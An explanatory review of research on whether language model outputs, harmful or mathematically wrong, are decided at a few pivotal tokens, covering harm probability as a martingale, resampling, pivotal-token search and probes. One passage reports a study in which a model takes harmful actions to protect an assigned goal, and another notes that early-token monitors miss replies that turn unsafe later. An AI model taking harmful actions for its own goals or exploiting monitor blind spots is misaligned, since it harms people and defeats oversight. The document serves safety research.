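# Are unsafe language model outputs decided at a few pivotal tokens?

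## What it means for an output to be decided at a token

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it writes a reply in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and picks each one partly at random. Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests, yet the same model can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Researchers disagree about where that difference arises. It could come from a single chance token in the middle of a reply, from the first few words, from something already fixed once the model has processed the prompt, or from reasoning that builds up over many sentences. Wrong answers to mathematics problems raise the same question, and some of the methods for studying it come from research on those errors.

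### How a model produces text

A language model generates text in a loop, which *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step. A neural network takes the prompt plus everything written so far, together called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the prefix and runs the network again, until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. The prefix is the network's only input, so an unlikely token, once drawn, becomes part of that input just as a likely one would.

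A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The network outputs a raw score for each token, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 a reply opens with "I" (as in "I can't help with that") with probability 0.9 and with "Sure" with probability 0.1, so the odds against "Sure" are 9 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds rise to 81 to 1, and at temperature 2 they fall to 3 to 1. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before drawing one.

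One refusal is therefore one draw from a range of possible replies. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, twenty times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, the replies to 18 to 28% of the prompts received more than one label out of refusal, partial answer and full compliance. Sampling does not explain all of this variation, because the label changed for 5 to 12% of prompts even at temperature 0. Larsen attributes those changes to rounding differences on graphics processors and inconsistency in the labelling model.

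Rare harmful replies take more runs to find. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models the same 313 harmful queries 10,000 times each. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. At temperature 1, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. The second figure depends heavily on accurate labelling, since a labeller that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the queries as having a harmful answer even if every answer were safe.

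### Harm probability and resampling

To say where an output was decided, one needs a number that can change along the way. Take a judge, meaning a classifier or model that labels a finished output as harmful or not. The harm probability $H_t$ is the chance that the model, carrying on by itself from the prefix that ends at token $t$, produces an output that the judge labels harmful:

$$H_t = \sum_y P(y \mid x_{\le t})\, h(y)$$

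Here $x_{\le t}$ is the prefix, $y$ runs over every complete output that begins with it, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) pictures all the texts a model could write as a tree. Each prefix opens a subtree, and one can average any score over the complete texts inside it. $H_0$ is the average for the prompt alone, which Angell and colleagues estimate. For a mathematics problem, the same definition with "correct" in place of "harmful" gives the success probability. Both probabilities depend on the temperature and the judge as well as on the model.

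Nobody can add up the whole tree, so researchers sample from it. In counterfactual resampling, they cut one recorded output, the base trace, just before some token and let the model write many complete continuations, called rollouts. The fraction that the judge labels harmful is an estimate of $H_{t-1}$. They do the same from just after the token to estimate $H_t$, and the difference between the two is the swing at that token. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, used this method on mathematics problems with 64 rollouts per position. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, also insert the other tokens that the model could plausibly have drawn at each position and sample onward from those. Under a distinction that Chatzi and colleagues draw, resampling is strictly an intervention and not a counterfactual, because fresh rollouts do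 not reuse the random numbers behind the original output and so cannot show what that particular output would have become. This does not affect estimates of $H_t$, which averages over the random numbers.

### How much there is to decide

If the next token comes from the model's own distribution, $H_t$ is just the weighted average of the values that $H_{t+1}$ might take:

$$H_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\le t})\, H(x_{\le t}w) = \mathbb{E}[H_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}]$$

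Upward and downward changes in the harm probability cancel on average, which makes it a martingale. When the output is complete, at token $T$, the harm probability is exactly 0 or 1, assuming the judge always gives the same text the same label.

Now write the whole journey, $H_T - H_0$, as the sum of the swings, and square it. The result contains every squared swing plus products of earlier swings with later ones. Whatever the earlier swing was, the later one averages to zero, so all those products vanish in expectation. What remains on the other side is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that has probability $H_0$. Therefore

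$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (H_{t+1}-H_t)^2\right] = H_0(1-H_0)$$

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive this result for the changing beliefs of a rational observer in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. Their example uses two fair coins, tossed one after the other, and tracks the probability that both land heads, which starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, for a squared movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, so the squared movements are 1/16 and 1/4, which add up to 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals 1/4 times 3/4.

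For a prompt with $H_0 = 0.5$, the total is 0.25. If one token moves the harm probability to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, the change is 0.4 either way. That token accounts for $0.4^2 = 0.16$ of the total, or 64%, which leaves 0.09 for all the other tokens combined. A trace that moves up or down in steps of 0.02 needs 625 steps on average to reach 0 or 1.

With $H_0 = 0.02$ the total is only 0.0196, so little can be decided at any token when averaged over runs. A single token could still account for the whole total if the probability of harm rose to 1 there on the 2% of runs that end up harmful and fell from 0.02 to 0 on the rest. Anyone who collected only the harmful runs would then see a jump from 0.02 to 1 every time, which is one reason to be careful about how traces were selected.

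The phrase "a few pivotal tokens" can then mean that a large share of $H_0(1-H_0)$ falls on few positions, which an experiment could refute. One would sample traces without regard to how they end, add up the two or three largest squared swings in each, average these sums over traces, and divide by $H_0(1-H_0)$. The phrase is fair if the result is 80%, but not if it's 5%. The expected squared swing over a sentence equals the sum of the expected squared swings over its tokens, so sentence-level and token-level accounts divide up the same total. The identity holds for the true probabilities, though, and noise in the estimates will inflate the measured swings.

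An improbable token is not necessarily pivotal. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to the token draws, comparing each drawn token with the probabilities the model had assigned. These prediction errors also average to zero, and their total expected squared size equals the expected sum of $1 - p$ over the drawn tokens, where $p$ is each token's probability. For a reply of 1,000 tokens with an average probability of 0.9, that sum is 100. The corresponding total for harm cannot exceed 0.25, however long the reply. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the gap means that most of the random draws in a long reply can barely affect the verdict.

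In at least one experiment, a single token clearly determines what follows. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 conflicts in which it could preserve an assigned goal only by doing harm. The model first answered with one token, standing for either the harmful option or refusal, and then had to act by calling one of two software tools. Jaipersaud and Creager also inserted each answer themselves, to measure what follows an answer the model would rarely give. The model made the harmful tool call about 98% of the time after the harmful token and about 3% of the time after the refusal token. If the two answers were equally likely, that one token would account for roughly 90% of the variance in whether the model made the harmful call.

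In most of the conflicts, the two answers were nowhere near equally likely. The probability of the harmful choice, and with it the rate of harmful action, was near 0 in 62 conflicts and near 1 in 135. Where the harmful answer has a probability of 99.9%, the same token accounts for less than 5% of a total of only about 0.02, yet inserting the other token would still reverse the action almost every time. So a token can strongly affect the outcome when someone inserts it, even if the model's own sampling at that position decides almost nothing. Experiments that force tokens measure the effect of inserting them, but measuring how much is decided at that position requires sampling from the model. The set-up was also designed to make the action depend on one answer, and Jaipersaud and Creager caution that the result may not extend to agents acting freely.

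### Four views of where the decision falls

- On the single-token view, an output turns on one draw or a handful of draws, which may fall anywhere in the text and on quite unremarkable words. Bigelow and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis about "forking tokens", and Ko and colleagues look for "cliff tokens", at which the success probability drops sharply.
- The opening-token view puts the decision in the first few words of the reply, where the model starts either to refuse or to comply and then continues as it began. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives this from safety training, whose learning signal concentrates on the early tokens that start a refusal.
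- On the before-the-text view, $H_0$ is already close to 0 or 1 for most prompts, and the tokens carry out something settled while the model processed the prompt. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking trace, the reasoning that some models write before their final response, and it ranked an eventual refusal above an eventual compliance 84 to 95% of the time.
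- The spread-out view holds that plans and sentences of reasoning move the probability by degrees, so that no one draw matters much. Much of the earlier work on failed reasoning that Ko and colleagues cite looks at steps, chunks or sentences for this sort of change.

Three of these views are about how to divide the total, while the before-the-text view is mostly a claim that there's hardly any total to divide. Larsen's counts give that claim some initial support for ordinary harmful prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the prompts got the same verdict in all twenty runs, and only 14% had fewer than sixteen matching verdicts. Twenty identical verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, though, since a prompt with $H_0 = 0.1$ would produce twenty safe replies about one time in eight. Stability also varied by type of request. 89% of the requests involving copyrighted material were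 unstable, but none of those about self-harm were. The argument over tokens is about prompts that could go either way and long reasoning, where a model may start without a settled answer.

A game of chess or Go resembles a base trace because it is a sequence of discrete choices with a definite result, and computer programs can score the position after every move. A graph of that score over a game looks much like a graph of $H_t$, with a blunder appearing as a sudden drop. However, a chess engine usually scores a position by assuming strong play from then on, whereas $H_t$ assumes that the model continues as it normally does. Play-by-play win probabilities in other sports provide a similar record. Augenblick and Rabin tested their identity on those for baseball games from 2006 to 2010 and found that it nearly held, with slightly less movement than it requires.

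### Why the answer matters

Testers first have to decide how many samples to take and from where. Larsen found that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Small probabilities add up in use. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one such output a day on average. If a few tokens account for most of the probability of harm, testers can branch at those tokens to find harmful continuations with fewer samples, but they would do better to vary the prompts if the prompt already determines whether the output is harmful.

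A monitor, a system that watches a model's output for signs of trouble, can stop watching early only if the output is decided early. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) relies on this, using the first few greedily decoded tokens to predict whether the model will refuse. That seems sound for the short refusals it deals with, since 87 of the 91 greedy refusals by one model on a set of harmful prompts began with the same words. A monitor that reads only the first few tokens would miss a long thinking trace that becomes unsafe halfway through.

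*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes preserving a model's safety during further training by constraining a small set of "safety tokens". It selects them by how much their probabilities differ between the safety-trained model and the original, without resampling, so they needn't be pivotal in the sense used here. Ko and colleagues come closer to testing pivotal tokens directly by training on single tokens at the positions where resampling found a drop. Accuracy rose more when the model had been unsure at that position than when it had been nearly certain of the bad token.

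## How resampling finds tokens that change the outcome

Two methods for finding pivotal tokens came out in December 2024. Bigelow and colleagues published Forking Paths Analysis, which samples continuations from every position in a trace. Microsoft's report on its model Phi-4 described pivotal token search, which repeatedly splits a trace in half, continuing only within segments where the success probability changes. Both groups were looking for tokens that change an answer, but the procedures would work the same way with a judge that labels harm.

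### Sampling from every position

Forking Paths Analysis starts from one base trace, decoded greedily, and the probabilities of the leading candidate tokens at each position. At every position, Bigelow and colleagues took up to ten candidates with a probability of at least 5%. They put each candidate into the trace, cut off everything after it, and had the model write 30 continuations. A second model then extracted the final answer from each continuation. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so they could study GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's ordinary paid service.

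This gives a distribution over final answers for each candidate $w$ at each position $t$, written $o_{t,w}$. Weighting the candidates by their probabilities gives the distribution for the position as a whole:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

Suppose the candidates at some position are "the", "a" and "his", with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each candidate has 30 continuations, of which 27, 6 and 15 respectively end in answer A. The share of answer A, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, is then $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.72$. If the trace has "the" at this position, the share of A rises from 0.72 to 0.90, a swing of 0.18.

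The paper's formula also weights each continuation by the probability of its text, which looks like a mistake. Sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so the extra weight counts their probability twice. The probability of a long text is the product of its tokens' probabilities and varies enormously between texts, so one or two of the 30 continuations could outweigh the rest. A plain average would avoid this. It's unclear how much the weighting affected the published results.

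To find sudden shifts, Bigelow and colleagues first reduced each position's distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the trace. They then fitted a statistical model that cuts this series into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates how probable each number and placement of cuts is. A sloping line can fit a slow drift without a cut. They counted a trace as having a change point if the odds in favour of at least one cut were above 9 to 1, a ratio they call a Bayes factor.

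Measuring distance from the start can miss a real shift. If the leading answer flips from B to C, and the two were equally likely at the start, the distance doesn't change. The software also reported false change points when a series was nearly flat, because it rescaled the series and treated tiny fluctuations as changes. Bigelow and colleagues reduced these false alarms by adding random noise to the series and tuning a noise setting by hand.

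Their main example is a question about an American actress whose correct answer is Robin Tunney. Up to token 34 of the trace, Robin Tunney is also the most common answer among the continuations. The trace then begins to name the actress born on June 19, 1972, and the next token is "Mia". From there, nearly every continuation ends in Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, but in 1967. With "Robin" at the same position, the continuations mostly end in other answers. The trace later gives Mia Sara a part in a film she wasn't in, but nearly all continuations were already ending in her name before that error. An estimate of the model's confidence is about 40% at the first token of this trace and close to 100% at the end. Greedy decoding could reach the less common answer because the most probable token at each step need not lead to the most probable answer.

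Some forks fell on much less meaningful tokens. In a word problem about electricity use, the leading answer was $3,528 if an opening bracket followed "weekly consumption" and $504 if "by" did, and both answers are wrong. The forks were not mainly at improbable tokens either. Across all the traces, change points were very slightly more likely at more probable tokens, although greedy traces contain few improbable ones.

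### Counting the tokens that the model did not draw

Change points concern the tokens that are in the trace. Bigelow and colleagues also asked how likely the model was to draw a different token that would have changed the outcome. They defined the hazard $h(t)$ as the total probability of all candidates at position $t$ that would move the answer distribution more than a set distance from where the trace's own token leaves it. Their usual setting was a distance of 0.6. If there are only two possible answers, that means moving at least 42 percentage points from one to the other. Survival is the chance of getting past every hazard so far:

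$$S(t) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(t')\bigr)$$

The paper instead gives the formula as one minus the product of the hazards, which cannot have produced the falling curves in its figures. With a hazard of 0.02 at each of 50 tokens, that formula gives almost exactly 1, whereas the running product of one minus each hazard gives 0.36. Another token with a hazard of 0.3 would lower the running product to about 0.25.

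Bigelow and colleagues applied both analyses to 30 items from each of seven tasks. They used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items with a change point | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
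| AQuA | Multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require combining facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story towards one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

In six of the seven tasks, most items had no change point, usually because GPT-3.5 stayed confident in one answer, as it did throughout CoinFlip. The percentages are rough. For example, 27% is eight of 30 items, which is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 44%.

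LastLetter is the exception, but many of its change points came at the very end, where the distribution stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer. A token that states the answer will always look pivotal if the answer was undecided until then. AQuA and MMLU also had many late change points. In one MMLU physics question, the distribution collapsed at the "9" of "9.8 m/s²". That token had a probability of 54%, against 29% for "8", even though the equation in the previous sentence works out to 8.9. These late changes are real, but they are weaker evidence for the single-token view than one in the middle of the reasoning, as in the Mia Sara trace.

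GPT-3.5 looks far more fragile when measured by survival than by change points. CoinFlip has no change points, yet its mean survival is only 0.20, and the two measures were uncorrelated across all the traces. The hazards apply only along the greedy trace, and a fresh reply usually leaves that trace early, at a choice of wording that doesn't affect the answer. A survival of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of fresh replies would give a different answer. Bigelow and colleagues also sampled whole replies from the start, 300 times per prompt, which directly measures how often the answer changes.

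More recent models show a similar pattern, at least when the unit is a reasoning step instead of a token. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 rollouts after every step of mathematics solutions by Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it changed the chance of reaching the solution's original final answer by more than 0.1. Such steps were fairly rare. Solutions to problems from AIME, a hard competition, almost always contained at least one, but solutions to easier problems often had none. The team also calibrated their change point method to find a shift in only 2% of simulated solutions where the chance stayed constant, which is more principled than tuning by hand.

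The main obstacle to using Forking Paths Analysis is the number of tokens it needs, about a million per trace, or $2 at GPT-3.5's prices. A trace of 100 tokens, with two plausible candidates at each position and 30 continuations per candidate, requires 6,000 continuations. If each uses 150 tokens, including the prompt and prefix, the total is roughly 900,000. Bigelow and colleagues found nearly the same number of change points with 10 to 20 continuations per candidate as with 30. Using the smaller number would reduce the total by a third or more. Longer traces need far more tokens, because they have more positions and each continuation is longer. A thinking trace 100 times as long would need roughly 10,000 times as many tokens, or 10 billion.

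### Searching by halves

Sampling from every position is wasteful if most of them don't affect the outcome. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes pivotal token search, which first compares the success probability before and after the whole trace. If the change meets a chosen threshold, the search cuts the trace in two and repeats the comparison on each half. It stops dividing a segment when the change across it falls below the threshold or the segment is a single token. Single tokens that still show a large enough change are pivotal. In a trace of 1,000 tokens with one pivotal token and no other changes, this takes about ten rounds of cutting, so the search estimates the success probability at around a dozen prefixes instead of a thousand.

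Take an invented trace of eight tokens that ends in a correct answer, with a threshold of 0.2:

| Tokens written so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The probability rises by 0.50 over the whole trace, so the search splits the trace after token 4. Over the second half, the probability rises from 0.55 to 1.00, which is enough for another split. Tokens 7 and 8 together add only 0.10, so the search drops them. Tokens 5 and 6 together add 0.35, and one more split shows that this increase comes entirely from token 6, so token 6 is pivotal.

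The first half goes from 0.50 to 0.55, a change of only 0.05, so the search stops there and never samples after token 3. It misses the drop of 0.30 at token 3 and the recovery of 0.35 at token 4, although the recovery is as large as the swing it did find. If the first cut had fallen after token 3, the search would have found both. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search is sure to find every pivotal token only when the success probability moves in nearly one direction throughout. A mistake that the model immediately corrects breaks this condition. If the search tracked the probability of harm instead, a reply that starts to turn harmful and then becomes safe again would also break it.

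Abdin and colleagues add that every token the search finds is pivotal. That is true if the probabilities are exact, but when they are estimated from a modest number of continuations, an ordinary token can cross the threshold by chance. To avoid this in their report's main illustration, they sampled 529 continuations after every token of a GPT-4o solution to a competition problem. With that many samples, each estimate is typically off by about two percentage points.

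The solution in that illustration started with a success probability of 0.31. The word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, raised the success probability sharply, and a later "(a", which had a probability of 0.12, lowered it again. Greedy decoding would have chosen "product" and "(b" at those points. Many other tokens in the solution were about as improbable as these two but had no such effect.

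### Training Phi-4 on single tokens

Abdin and colleagues built the search to produce training data. Phi-4's training included direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, and trains the model to make the accepted one more probable relative to the other. Both are usually complete responses, so training can reinforce bad tokens in an accepted response. The GPT-4o solution, for example, ended correctly, so it would count as accepted, and training would push every token in it to become more probable. The push would be especially strong for the "(a" that nearly ruined the solution, because that token was so improbable.

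In pivotal token search, the two responses in each pair are single tokens, and the prompt is the question plus the trace up to the pivotal position. The accepted token raises the success probability, and the rejected token lowers it. Abdin and colleagues could take both tokens from rollouts they had already sampled. They used only questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8 because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard questions, as the identity for expected squared swings also implies.

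Many of the rejected tokens weren't errors. In one algebra problem, Phi-4 succeeded more often when it started by cross-multiplying than when it started by multiplying both sides by each denominator, though both methods were equally valid. In a physics question, "the" was a better token than "that" after the word "Given". A pivotal token may therefore reveal more about which approaches a particular model handles well than about where its reasoning went wrong.

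The first round of preference training used about 250,000 pairs, over half of them from multiple-choice questions and most of the rest from mathematics and programming. Only 3,000 pairs concerned safety or questions whose answers the model didn't know. This round raised Phi-4's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.3 to 53.6, and its score on the MATH benchmark from 77.1 to 80.5. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 66.2 to 63.0.

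Phi-4 then had a second round of training on complete responses rated by GPT-4o. Abdin and colleagues also tried the second round alone, and the results suggest that single-token training mattered most for mathematics. On MATH, the second round alone reached only 77.6, while both rounds together reached 80.4. On GPQA, the second round alone reached 52.4, close to the 53.6 from pivotal tokens, and both together reached 56.1. But the two rounds used different questions and different kinds of pairs. Isolating the effect of choosing pivotal tokens would require training on the same questions with complete responses or with randomly picked tokens, and the comparison includes neither. The improvement shows that the method produces useful training data, but it is weak evidence that a few tokens decide most answers.

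### Testing only the likeliest alternatives

Pivotal token search tests only some positions, but it needs many rollouts at each one. The work on cliff tokens, for example, used 64. Other researchers reduce the total by resampling whole sentences or by pooling small samples from neighbouring positions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses no random sampling. It takes a correct greedy solution and, at each position, replaces the token with the model's second choice, continues greedily, and checks the answer. It then does the same with the third choice. If both answers are wrong, it labels the original token "critical".

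Applying this test to 1,000 solutions by the model Qwen2.5-7B took half an hour on eight graphics processors with the positions run in parallel, compared with 13 hours one position at a time. Ruan and colleagues report a 25-fold speed-up, but it comes from running positions in parallel, which also works for random rollouts. The test itself saves computation by using only two continuations per position.

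Between 6.7% and 11.6% of tokens were critical, depending on the model. Numbers made up more than 80% of the critical tokens from Qwen2.5-7B and more than half of those from Llama 3.1 8B. We would expect this test to pick out numbers, because changing the 6 in "2 × 3 = 6" to a 7 will probably make the answer wrong. A competent model almost never writes the 7, but the test ignores how likely the alternatives are and measures only the effect of forcing a token.

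The original token's probability limits how large the swing can be. Let $p$ be that probability and $s$ the success probability after the token. The success probability before the token is an average over all candidates, so it is at least $ps$, even if every alternative fails. The swing can therefore be no larger than $(1-p)s$. Critical tokens in Qwen2.5-7B had an average probability of 0.905, so their average swing was below 0.1, less than half the change of 0.2 that Abdin and colleagues marked as pivotal in the GPT-4o solution. Non-critical tokens had almost the same average probability, 0.904, so the model wasn't especially unsure at the critical ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.525, so the swings could have been much larger.

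A single greedy continuation is also a crude measure of success, because an alternative token that leads to the right answer 45% of the time may fail the test just like one that never does. The test requires a trace that ended correctly, so it can't find the token at which a failed solution went wrong.

Even so, critical tokens are useful for training. Ruan and colleagues trained five models on correct solutions, once on every token and once on only the critical tokens, and measured average accuracy over eleven mathematics benchmarks. Training on critical tokens gave higher accuracy for all five models, by 6.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran a kind of control that the Phi-4 comparison lacked, training on the same number of tokens but choosing those where the model was most uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B this gave 55.4%, compared with 52.8% for all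 tokens and 59.2% for critical ones. The substitution test therefore identifies something that matters for learning, even if most of the tokens it selects would be only slightly pivotal under sampling.

### Predicting the result without rollouts

Bigelow and colleagues suggested that one might avoid sampling entirely by predicting forks from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes at each token. A year later, Zur, Geiger, Bigelow and a fourth researcher tried this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025). They ran Forking Paths Analysis on answers by Llama-3.2 3B, then trained a linear probe, a very simple predictor, to estimate the distribution over final answers from the hidden state at one token. The probe's Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction, was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

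To test how much of this was already in the text, Zur and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it processed the same words. That probe scored 0.19, so most of the information could be recovered from the text. Llama's own hidden states added a smaller amount, some of which may reflect differences between the two models. The evidence is also limited to only ten mathematics questions. The test held out token positions rather than whole questions, and neighbouring positions tend to have similar outcome distributions, so a probe might do well without generalising to new questions. Training the probe still required the full million-token analysis of each trace.

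In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to push Llama towards a particular answer by adding a fixed pattern to its hidden states. In one trace, on a question about the profit from selling a book, this worked fairly often until the model wrote "loss" at token 114, and almost never afterwards. The outcome distribution also shifted abruptly at that token. Across token positions, the push worked better where the desired answer was already more likely, with a moderate correlation of 0.57. This supports the resampling result, because the change point also appeared under an intervention that doesn't replace any tokens.

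*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, an ICML 2026 paper, extends the idea to whole sentences. It reports that small probes can identify the sentences that resampling marks as important, using many orders of magnitude less compute than hundreds of rollouts per prompt. The paper takes this as a sign that such measures capture something real in the model's computation rather than artefacts. That is plausible, since probes could not predict pure noise, but they could predict a systematic error in the resampling as easily as a real effect.

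Methods that take less compute than resampling can also measure something else. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) call a reasoning step important if the model can't reach the correct answer once they delete it. They deleted steps in groups because deleting a single token or step often had no measurable effect. Their probes distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy in five models, using only hidden states from before the model generated the later steps. Guessing would score 50%, and they left out the intermediate cases, so accuracy on all steps would probably be lower. Deletion and resampling can also give different results for the same step. A lucky insight may raise the success probability from 0.3 to 0.9 and yet be removable because the next step repeats it.

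Another shortcut is to interrupt the reasoning and see which answer the model favours. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) read the model's scores for the possible answers after every step. Typically the favoured answer kept changing at first and then became stable, with the shift often happening within one step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of performance. Reading the scores requires no rollouts, but the answer the model favours when interrupted can differ from the one it would give after finishing. Halfway through a long calculation, its guess may be wrong even though nearly every continuation would reach the right result. A late change in the guess can then look like a decision even though the probability of finishing with the right answer has hardly changed.

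Asking another language model to read the trace and point out the steps that mattered takes the least compute, but it works poorly. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right at most 60% of the time. It had not been trained on the task, but text classifiers that had been also did worse than the probes. Du and colleagues found that capable judges beat a simple baseline but stayed well below the best score possible given the noise in the labels. In one of their examples, a geometry solution contains two sentences in which the model wonders whether it has made a mistake. The first left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. A judge trained on resampled labels came close to the best possible score on solutions that ended wrongly, but not on those that ended correctly.

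*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) also resamples only once, using the rollouts to label training data and then training a forecaster to estimate the same statistics from a single trace. Any error in the rollouts carries over into the forecaster, and checking it on a new model or a new kind of prompt requires sampling again.

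## The case that single tokens push an answer into error

Wrong answers to mathematics problems offer the best evidence for the single-token view. A program can check the final number, so nobody has to judge what counts as failure, and one wrong symbol can make every later step wrong. In an example from Ko and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B has to factorise 1,092 and writes a 7 where the correct factorisation has a 3. Most continuations after the 7 end in a wrong answer, although the model could still have solved the problem just before writing it.

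### Critical tokens

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) presented an early version of the idea in *Critical Tokens Matter*. They sampled 64 rollouts after every token of wrong solutions, and called a token critical if it was the first from which no rollout reached the right answer, provided that the success rate also stayed below 5% at every later token. (Ruan and colleagues use "critical" differently, for tokens that fail their substitution test.) In one word problem the critical token was "owed", but many rollouts succeeded if the model wrote "paid" instead.

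Lin and colleagues examined 200 wrong solutions by Llama 3 8B, half from GSM8K and half from the harder MATH benchmark, and found a critical token in 199 of them. This is weaker support than it seems, because the definition of a critical token nearly guarantees the result. A wrong solution ends with a success probability of zero, so some token must be the first from which the probability stays close to zero. Even a solution whose success probability falls from 50% to zero in a hundred small steps has a critical token, near the end of the decline.

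They then banned the critical token, so the model had to choose another one at that position. About 30% of the continuations were now correct, and 64 attempts produced at least one right answer for over 90% of the problems. But how much the critical token lowers the chance of success also depends on how likely the model was to choose an alternative. If the critical token had a probability of 90%, the success probability just before it was only $0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.03$, so choosing that token could lower it by at most 0.03.

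Ko and colleagues later resampled from just before critical tokens without banning any tokens. In wrong solutions by seven models on three benchmarks, the average success rate from that point was never above 15%. A critical token therefore tends to come at the end of a decline in the success rate, after most of the drop has happened.

Critical tokens differed from the mistakes a human reader would mark in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. On MATH, 31 critical tokens came after the marked error, so the model could still have corrected its visible mistake before reaching them. Another 56 came before the marked error, which is more surprising because the solution was almost certain to fail before it contained anything a reader would call wrong.

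Running 64 rollouts at every token of a whole training set would cost too much, so Lin and colleagues also developed a shortcut called contrastive estimation. They train one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones, then compare the probabilities that the two copies give to each token $y_t$ of a wrong solution:

$$\log s_t = (1+\beta)\log P^{p}(y_t) - \beta \log P^{n}(y_t) - \log Z$$

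$P^p$ is the probability from the copy trained on correct solutions, and $P^n$ is the probability from the other copy. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the second copy counts, and $Z$ rescales the scores so they add up to 1 over the vocabulary. A low score $s_t$ marks a suspicious token. Suppose $\beta$ is 1. The first copy gives "owed" a probability of 0.1 and "paid" 0.5, while the second gives "owed" 0.6 and "paid" 0.2. Before rescaling, "owed" scores $0.1^2/0.6 \approx 0.02$ and "paid" scores $0.5^2/0.2 = 1.25$.

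On GSM8K, this takes as little as 0.002% of the computation that rollouts need. Lin and colleagues use the scores as weights in preference training, so that it mostly penalises the suspicious tokens in a wrong solution. When Ko and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.2% to 84.7%, compared with 83.2% for ordinary preference training. However, the score identifies tokens that are typical of wrong solutions, which may not be the tokens that caused the failure.

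### Cliff tokens

Ko and colleagues look for the drop itself. They estimate the success probability $\hat p_t$ after every token from 64 rollouts, and call a token a cliff if the drop $\Delta_t = \hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t$ satisfies

$$\Delta_t > 0.1 + 1.645 \cdot \mathrm{SE}_t, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_t = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}$$

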